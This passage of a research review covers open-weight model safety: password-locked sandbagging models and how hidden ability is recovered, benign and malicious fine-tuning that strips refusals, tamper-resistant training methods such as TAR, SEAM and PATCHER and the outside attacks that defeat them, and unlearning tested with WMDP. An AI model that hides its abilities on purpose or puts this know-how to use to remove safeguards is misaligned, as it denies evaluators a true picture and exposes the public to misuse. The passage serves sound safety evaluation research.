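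For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so the model clearly had the ability already. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

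Recovery was less reliable when the researchers had no good answers to show the model and could only mark its attempts right or wrong. Training on these marks worked well for coding, but poorly for mathematics when the model was imitating one so weak that it produced hardly any correct attempts to reward.

The lock might have been unusually weak because the team had added it to a finished model, so they trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

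Later work mostly supports these results. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven locked models with up to 32 billion weights by altering their internal activity without retraining them. The method failed on models treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal processing of chosen topics.

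Fine-tuning can also fail. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought two password-locked Mistral models to average scores of only 18 to 39 per cent, whereas five worked examples in the prompt brought them to 51 and 58 per cent. Failed fine-tuning therefore does not show that an ability is absent, and prompting sometimes reveals more than changing the weights does. Successful fine-tuning can also mislead. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored full performance in every locked model by training on one correct demonstration, but the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging.

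Password locks show that a model can retain an ability it almost never displays. They are only an analogy for safety training, because the experimenters chose a simple rule for the locked models to follow and did not try to make the lock resist retraining.

### The shallow-change explanation

So little training is enough, according to the usual explanation, because safety training makes a small change to behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

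*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls current safety training shallow because it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Making stock refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training made it about as safe as a safety-trained model. On this account, once an answer has begun without a refusal, little stops the model from continuing much as it would have before safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it presents a design that extends the effect of training over a longer passage where the model assesses the request. Shallowness therefore seems to result from how developers train models, and they may be able to change it.

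Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe safety training as a matter of routing. Pretraining already gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and safety training connects them to refusals. To test how fragile the connection is, they measured how strongly small changes to the weights affect a refusal. For each block of weights they calculated

F = average of g gᵀ

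where g lists how much the log-probability of the correct response changes as each weight changes. The largest eigenvalue of F gives the sensitivity in the direction where it is greatest. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals in part of the final layer, but only 1.2-fold in the equivalent test with science questions.

The share of unsafe answers rose from almost zero to 85.7 per cent in some models, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. Retraining on a few safety examples restored the refusals. Even without retraining, starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers. The phrase contained no new knowledge about safety, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to refuse.

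The broadest test so far is Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests by reading the internal states of eight models. They then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to 138 versions that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. To see how well the distinction survived, they calculated

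d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

and divided the result for each fine-tuned model by the result for its original. A value of 1 means that the two kinds of request are as easy to separate as before. At the end of the user's request, the value stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it fell to a median of 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened, against 0.87 in the others. The models had kept the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it had less effect on what they did next.

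The classifier may be detecting information that the model never uses, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about causes. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the value at the end of the request was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusals, so part of the near-perfect result depended on the test set. The experiment also tests whether a model can tell that a request is harmful, not whether it knows how to fulfil it. The unchanged accuracy scores in the Safety Gap experiments provide the evidence on that second question.

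Some findings count against the simplest version of the explanation. Guo and colleagues place the fault mainly in the last layers, but in five of Cao and colleagues' eight models the change was visible by the middle of the network. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training involved weights in the early layers and altered the quality of the models' judgements, not only the format of their answers. That paper studied post-training in general, not refusals. Still, it is safer to say that safety training leaves most knowledge usable than that it touches only the surface of a model.

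### Honest users can lose the safeguard by accident

The Safety Gap experiments support Özcan and colleagues' warning about accidental damage. Fine-tuning on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with biology requests from 0 to 74 per cent, about as much as the 51 harmful examples did. The 405-billion-parameter model's compliance rose from 3 to 60 per cent.

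Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, but not always. *SafeTune* (2026) found that 15 of 16 models refused less afterward. In Cao and colleagues' larger set, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. General instruction-following data usually weakened refusals, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. For example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began to answer a request for help with robbing a bank after training on general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed compliance by up to 26 points.

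Training in a specialist field can make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, while UltraMedical was consistently safer.

The erosion seems to depend on how fine-tuning changes the weights, not only on how much. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared a real fine-tuning run with random changes of the same size to the weights. The real run raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in directions that do not affect safety, but then curves towards directions that do. The paper proves that some degradation is inevitable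 under its assumptions. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the degradation can still be small, since 54 of their models stayed within ten points of the original.

This makes the default less valuable to honest users. People who run a model unchanged keep its refusals, but a company that fine-tunes the model for its own work may lose them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware of the loss. They also found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could shift the safety score considerably, which makes the loss hard to check for.

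An honest company can, however, repair the damage easily. It can add a few safety examples, as Guo and colleagues did, or filter requests with a classifier built on the original model. Cao and colleagues expect such a classifier to keep working after harmless fine-tuning. Methods that restrain the fine-tuning itself also helped in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but they helped less as the amount of data grew.

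### From test answers to harm

None of these experiments measured harm. The compliance questions in the Safety Gap Toolkit came from another AI model and have no answer key, so a model can count as complying with a dangerous request even if its answer is wrong. Multiplying compliance by accuracy assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the product will be too high if this is false. Guessing also raises the product, since a model that complied with everything and chose its multiple-choice answers at random would score 0.25.

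Answering a four-option multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a project. Someone trying to make a weapon would need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to work out why an attempt had failed. No one in these experiments tried to complete such a task with a model's help, and there was no comparison group using a search engine or an older model, so the results cannot show how much releasing a model's weights adds to what people can already do.

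The tests could also understate what someone who holds the weights could achieve. Greenblatt and colleagues note that password-locked models reveal little about the abilities a model might gain from tools or further training, and a holder can use both. It is also unclear how far the results extend to newer systems. Dombrowski and colleagues saw the gap widen with size in only two families of models, and Cao and colleagues exclude models that reason before they answer, such as gpt-oss, from their claims about behaviour.

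## Experiments on training that is meant to survive tampering

Developers had not designed the safety training in Llama or GPT-3.5 to withstand fine-tuning, so its quick failure shows little about how well training designed for that purpose could work. Several research groups have since tried to develop such training. Most let a simulated attacker fine-tune the model during training, then adjust the weights to make that attack fail. If a safeguard of this kind held up against outside teams, it would be the clearest evidence against the claim that safety training does not constrain a determined person who has the weights.

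Training a model to resist tampering is a reasonable idea because a model's starting weights strongly affect how easily it learns something new. This is why a pretrained model can learn a task from a few examples and a randomly initialized network cannot. If developers can find weights that make useful tasks easy to learn, they might also find weights that make harmful tasks hard to learn.

### Self-destructing models

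Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to build models that stay useful for ordinary tasks but are expensive to adapt to a chosen harmful one. Their test of success was economic: an adversary should gain nothing by starting from the published model. Suppose the adversary has a set Dₙ of n examples of the harmful task and uses the best adaptation method f they can afford. The benefit of having the published weights θ is then

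E(θ) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

where M measures performance on the harmful task, θʳ is a set of random weights, and each maximum is over the available methods. An ideal self-destructing model has a benefit of zero or less, which would put it at the ceiling on recovery cost, since the adversary might as well start from scratch.

The researchers tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies without gendered pronouns. The model was meant to identify each person's profession but be hard to adapt to identifying the person's gender. The gender task stood in for a state's use of software to pick out members of a minority. During training, a simulated adversary repeatedly fine-tuned the model for a few steps, and the researchers then changed the original weights so that the adversary would have done worse.

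Simulating attacks of just 16 steps during training was enough to make test adversaries do only about as well as if they had started with random weights, even when they trained for up to 1,000 steps and searched through 50 combinations of settings. An older method that tried to erase the information without simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect. This was a small experiment on a single narrow task, and Henderson and colleagues warned against over-confidence because they expected adversaries to learn to overcome some of these techniques.

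### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a modern chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method is called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses knowledge of a subject by scrambling the model's internal representations of it. Training then repeats four steps:

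1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model, in the main experiments for 64 steps.
2. Measure how much harmful knowledge or behaviour the attacked copy shows.
3. Change the original weights in the direction that would have made the attacked copy safer.
4. In the same update, penalise the original model for getting worse at ordinary text or for representing it differently.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

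λ₁ · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average is over the simulated attacks. L_TR is large when the attacked copy is dangerous, L_retain is large when the original has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs set how much each term counts. Calculating exactly how a change to the original would carry through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take too much computing, so TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies to the original the correction that would have made the copy less dangerous.

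The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the adversary's error as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a large language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack soon recovered and the error fell again. For suppressing knowledge, they rewarded uncertainty instead, so that the attacked copy would spread its predictions over many possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

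The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The scores after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning for biology and 24 for the other subjects. The last column shows accuracy on a test of general knowledge that leaves out subjects related to the WMDP questions.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
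|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Other methods of suppressing biological knowledge averaged between 61 and 66 per cent after the same attacks. If TAR's results had held up, they would have been a serious problem for the capability-transfer view. TAR also reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A few attacks still succeeded, including some that used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Tamirisa and colleagues thought future work could fix these weaknesses, and showed that training against a particular attack could fix a particular one.

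TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 per cent of the time against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Making an attack ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which has a different aim. An attacker may succeed in changing the model, but the change should leave it useless for any task.

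The method relies on gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly, and fine-tuning moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Let gₐ be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small step of size η that improves the model on harmful examples changes its error on ordinary examples by about

−η ‖gₐ‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(gₐ, g_b)

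Normally the cosine might be positive, so that learning one kind of text helps a little with the other. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposing directions and the cosine is negative. Every step towards harmful answers then raises the error on ordinary text. The full objective is

L = L_ul + α L_up + β L_sd

where L_sd is the cosine. L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers found that this also helped preserve ordinary ability.

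Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They report that weak attacks produced little harmful behaviour and that strong ones made the model collapse, a result they call a "no-win situation" for adversaries. They assumed that the attacker has the weights and can adjust the attack, but attacks only by fine-tuning on harmful answers.

Even if SEAM works as described, only the attacker's altered copy collapses. The attacker still has the original download and can try a different attack, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. SEAM's objective makes the gradients oppose each other at the published weights, but it does not guarantee that they will still do so once an attacker has moved the weights some distance from that point.

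### Running the same attacks again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier method by Rosati and others that pushes a model's representations of harmful requests towards random noise. A Llama 2 model with RepNoise reportedly still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but a later version claims only "hundreds of steps".

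Qi and colleagues first repeated the developers' own attacks using the developers' code. They chose three attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, two of which had failed completely in the original tests, while the third had raised the score to only about 45 per cent. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The original results fell within the range they saw, but the most successful run of each attack scored more than 60 per cent, close to the undefended model. RepNoise failed in a similar way, as at two of the three attack strengths they tried, the most successful of five runs made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

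Only the best run matters to an attacker, who can keep that copy of the model and delete the rest. An average over many attacks can hide the ones that succeed. The first version of the TAR paper averaged its biology results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on a single approach. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, and both broke the safeguard. If a model scored 27 per cent after 26 attacks and 65 per cent after the other two, the average would still be below 30 per cent.

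Small changes to the attacks made them succeed more reliably. The TAR model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the team suspected that much of the protection came from this instability. When they used an attack that avoided the spike, the error fell smoothly to zero. TAR therefore seems to have kept some of the weakness that its designers tried to remove by rewarding uncertainty.

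The knowledge also appears to have stayed in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless text that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored the biology score, although this text should not have taught the model the missing knowledge. With TAR's first published model, just changing the format of the questions raised accuracy from about 25 to more than 45 per cent. A second version fixed this problem but was over-sensitive to harmless biology questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour.

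These tests used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack the two methods were built to resist. Someone with the weights can also manipulate prompts or the model's internal representations, which *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues can take far fewer resources. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two simple attacks that involve no training raised success rates against recent defences from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent.

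Qi and colleagues do not dismiss the research. They compare a good safeguard to a burglary-resistant safe with a TL-15 rating, which means it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers don't expect such a safe to hold forever, but they know from the rating what it can withstand. Qi and colleagues want developers of safeguards to be equally clear about which attacks they have tested and for how long.

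### Thousands of steps or a few hundred

Casper and colleagues describe a wider gap between developers' claims and outside tests. Research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas outside testers find that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) repeats this comparison but gives both figures in steps.

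One step of fine-tuning usually processes a batch of examples, so with 32 examples in each batch, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. Some of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from comparing steps with examples. But TAR's original claim was in steps, and Qi and colleagues defeated the safeguard with attacks of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed number.

Developers usually test a fixed list of attacks and report how many the model survives, while outside testers can keep searching until an attack works. A safeguard may survive 5,000 steps of one attack and fail within 500 steps of another, and both numbers would be correct. The smaller number is more relevant to a determined holder of the weights, who can choose the attack.

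### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to make such comparisons fairer. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence such as TAR.

Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, which represents an honest user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, and the last altered the model's internal representations while it was running. For each combination of model and attack, software searched 40 configurations for the most damaging one, for a total of 7,560 trials.

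An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth of its original value. Without this limit, the search could select attacks that produced a model that complied with harmful requests but was too impaired to answer them competently. In one unrestricted search, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

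Even with this limit, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score of every model above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The attacks were almost as effective on average, which suggests that an attacker would not need much luck to find one that worked. Preliminary tests on larger models gave similar results, with scores of up to 0.88 for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.93 for a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

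TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. Before any attack, however, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of this loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Since the grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, part of the fall in harmfulness could reflect a less able model. CRL, another of the defences, preserved the MMLU-Pro score but lowered the worst-case harmfulness score by only 0.01. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, after which the average harmfulness score was 0.26 instead of 0.35.

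The team also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the default settings from each defence's original paper. Four changed the average score after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. One of these four was SDD, which, like SEAM, is meant to make a maliciously fine-tuned model perform badly. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

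Because some of these defences were designed for milder threats, Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. They then searched for the best settings for two of the defences. Tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning a version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still scored at least 0.82.

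The weakened attack resembles what might happen to an honest company whose training data contains a few bad examples, so these defences may be useful there. The full-strength results show that current defences do not keep a model refusing when its holder wants it to comply. The results are weaker evidence about whether defences can suppress knowledge, because TamperBench measured refusals, while TAR's strongest claims were about suppressing knowledge of certain subjects. The study also left out models whose developers had filtered dangerous material from the training data.

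### Longer simulated attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, offers a possible reason for the earlier failures: the simulated attacks were too short. Simulating longer ones is expensive if each update to the defence needs a new attack. The paper's method, PATCHER, therefore runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as an "attack vector" δ, and reuses it for many updates. The defender minimises

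α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the error on safe answers to harmful requests and α, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, divides the effort between the attacked and unattacked model. The model thus learns to refuse both as it stands and after the recorded attack. In the main experiments, each 300-step attack served 1,000 updates. A fresh attack for every update would have taken 300,000 steps.

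The researchers support this with a bound on the error in the defender's training signal, relative to the signal it would get from the real attack. For small steps of size η, the error is at most about

η [M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit how sharply the error surfaces curve, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradients relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulated attack to match the real one removes the second part, but the first part remains and grows with the length of the real attack. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and step size as the simulated one, although a real attacker can choose both.

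PATCHER protected a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights much better than ordinary safety fine-tuning did. The attack trained the model for 2,000 steps on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. Afterward, according to the main automated judge, the share of harmful answers averaged 21 per cent over three sets of requests, compared with 51 per cent for the model given ordinary safety fine-tuning. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, PATCHER reduced the share on one of the sets from 91 to 56 per cent.

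The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. The researchers repeated the main comparison with four other language models:

| Judge | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | PATCHER | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (main judge) | 51.1% | 20.9% | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% | 4.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% | 5.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% | 4.0 |

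PATCHER led with all five judges, but its lead was small with four of them. The main judge may still be right. A student checked a sample of 650 answers and, on each set of requests, agreed with at least about three-quarters of that judge's verdicts that an answer was harmful.

PATCHER's advantage also shrank when the attack was less like the simulated one. After an attack using one unfamiliar set of harmful examples, 71 per cent of answers on one test were harmful, compared with 76 per cent for ordinary safety fine-tuning. The researchers then tried attacks that someone familiar with the method might choose. Changing the training algorithm raised the overall rate of harmful answers to about 45 per cent in one case, and some LoRA attacks raised it above 60 per cent. The researchers acknowledge these remaining weaknesses and suggest training against more varied attacks, as do Casper and colleagues.

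The protection also disadvantaged honest users. When the researchers used LoRA to teach the protected model mathematics, it reached 17 to 20 per cent accuracy, compared with about 30 per cent after full fine-tuning. LoRA is popular because it is cheap, so this could matter to people who adapt models on small budgets.

PATCHER is a useful advance, mainly because it makes long simulated attacks practical, but it does not yet show that a determined holder can be stopped. The paper tests models of 8 billion weights or fewer, uses mostly harmless training mixtures for the main attack, and reports some attacks that work against the method. TAR also looked strong until outside researchers tested it, and PATCHER would need to withstand a search like TamperBench's before it could count as evidence that such a holder can be stopped.

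### Whether a higher price is worth having

Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning to remove these safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on the models from *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $200, or two cents a step. If the cost per step rose in proportion to model size, the same number of steps on a model 100 times as large would cost about $20,000. The post points out that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps changes with model size, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

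Supporters of this research can reasonably say that such costs are worth imposing. Many people who would misuse a model have little money or skill, and some will give up after a few failed attempts. Honest users also benefit if their safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues proposed their method as one layer among several, and Qi and colleagues count protection against weaker threats as progress. The field is also young, and a method that now adds $200 to the cost of an attack may lead to one that adds much more.

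One argument against tamper-resistant training is that only the first person to unlock a model has to pay for it, because the unlocked copy can then be shared. Even $20,000 would not stop a well-funded group that wanted to cause serious harm. The training can also make the model less capable for everyone who uses it, and in TAR's case the loss was large. A safeguard that looks stronger than it is could also persuade a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have held back.

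If tamper-resistant training barely reduces a model's ordinary abilities, it is worth adding to a model that the developer would have published anyway, because it will prevent some accidents and some casual misuse. On present evidence, it is not a good reason to publish a model that would be too dangerous without it.

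## Experiments on removing knowledge after training

If the contents of the weights matter more than the model's refusals, a developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model might try to remove it through further training, called unlearning. If it worked, unlearning would suit open-weight releases well, because little dangerous knowledge would be left for someone who stripped out the refusals. The developer could also test the model first and remove only the dangerous knowledge it found, without repeating the pretraining.

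The idea of removing knowledge from a trained model came from privacy law. European rules let people ask companies to delete their data, so researchers looked for ways to make a model behave, without much computation, as if it had never seen a particular record. When the target is a dangerous subject, nobody can list every document the model learned it from, so developers work from samples and hope the removal extends to the rest.

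### What WMDP measures

Researchers usually test unlearning with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release, so scores from different papers may not cover exactly the same questions.

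The questions cover material that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it, but not that knowledge itself. The team also removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the more sensitive ones.

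Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The first claim holds only if the low score reflects ignorance, because a model that has learned to answer badly gets the same score.

### Two ways to unlearn

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

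L = L_retain − L_forget

where each term is the model's prediction error on that set. Ordinary training lowers the error. The minus sign makes this training raise it on the forget set, so that the correct continuation becomes less and less likely. A variant called maximum entropy trains the model to treat every continuation of the forget text as equally likely.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. RMU scrambles these numbers for the forget set and holds them steady for the retain set, by minimising

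L = average ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · average ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the model in training and the original model, x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α weights the second term. When a question touches the forgotten subject, the later layers receive something close to noise. Li and colleagues developed the method under the name CUT, and that version took the direction from the difference between prompts describing the model as a novice and as an expert.

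The table gives their results. Guessing scores 25 per cent on all the multiple-choice tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% | 7.33 → 7.20 |
| Yi, 34 billion weights | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% | 7.65 → 7.11 |

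Overall ability held up well, but the smaller model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

"The WMDP Benchmark" tested whether its unlearning method left hidden knowledge in the model. Simple classifiers that read the model's activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated prompt attack that broke the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500. But the method was designed mainly for companies that serve a model from their own machines, and these checks did not include retraining, the obvious thing for someone who holds the weights to try. The method also changed only three layers, leaving most of the weights unchanged.

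### Removed or hidden

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If unlearning has worked, the weights should look no different from those of a model that had originally learned 1949.

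Nobody can calculate this for a real model, but an examiner can test it in practice by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups, retraining the model on one group and questioning it about the other. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone work out the rest.

Suppose a model is tested on the founding years of 1,000 organisations, choosing between two neighbouring years each time. It gets 95 per cent right before unlearning and 50 per cent afterwards, no better than chance. The examiner then retrains it on the answers for 800 of the organisations and tests it on the other 200. A model that had lost the information would get about 100 right and would very rarely get more than 120. This one gets 180. The retraining did not include those answers, and luck can't plausibly explain the score, so the information must have been in the weights all along. Unlearning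 had probably produced one general behaviour, such as answering badly whenever a question concerns a founding date, and retraining on 800 organisations removed that behaviour for the other 200 as well.

Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and the birthdays of invented people. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format.

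They tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they considered only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other material. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. In the invented example, if retraining left the original model at 190 out of 200, the rate would be 180/190, or about 95 per cent.

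For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was applied so forcefully that accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of historical dates.

The invented birthdays gave a different result. Llama had never seen them, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. That is close to complete removal, because a model that guesses among four options still gets a quarter right. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests that teach a model something new and then remove it will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

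As a control, the same retraining was applied to a copy of Llama that had not previously been trained on any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the birthdays left out of the retraining, so the retraining itself was not supplying the answers.

A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because if unlearning hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 per cent, but retraining might not undo other kinds of hiding. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next.

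### Relearning from harmless text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a holder who has none of the forgotten material can sometimes restore the knowledge by retraining on loosely related text. Hu and colleagues unlearned hazardous knowledge from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on a small amount of harmless public text that did not contain the answers to the test questions. Another AI model graded the models' written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain set) and 6.2 after relearning, close to the level before unlearning. RMU was partly an exception, because relearning restored multiple-choice answers but not the ability to complete sentences.

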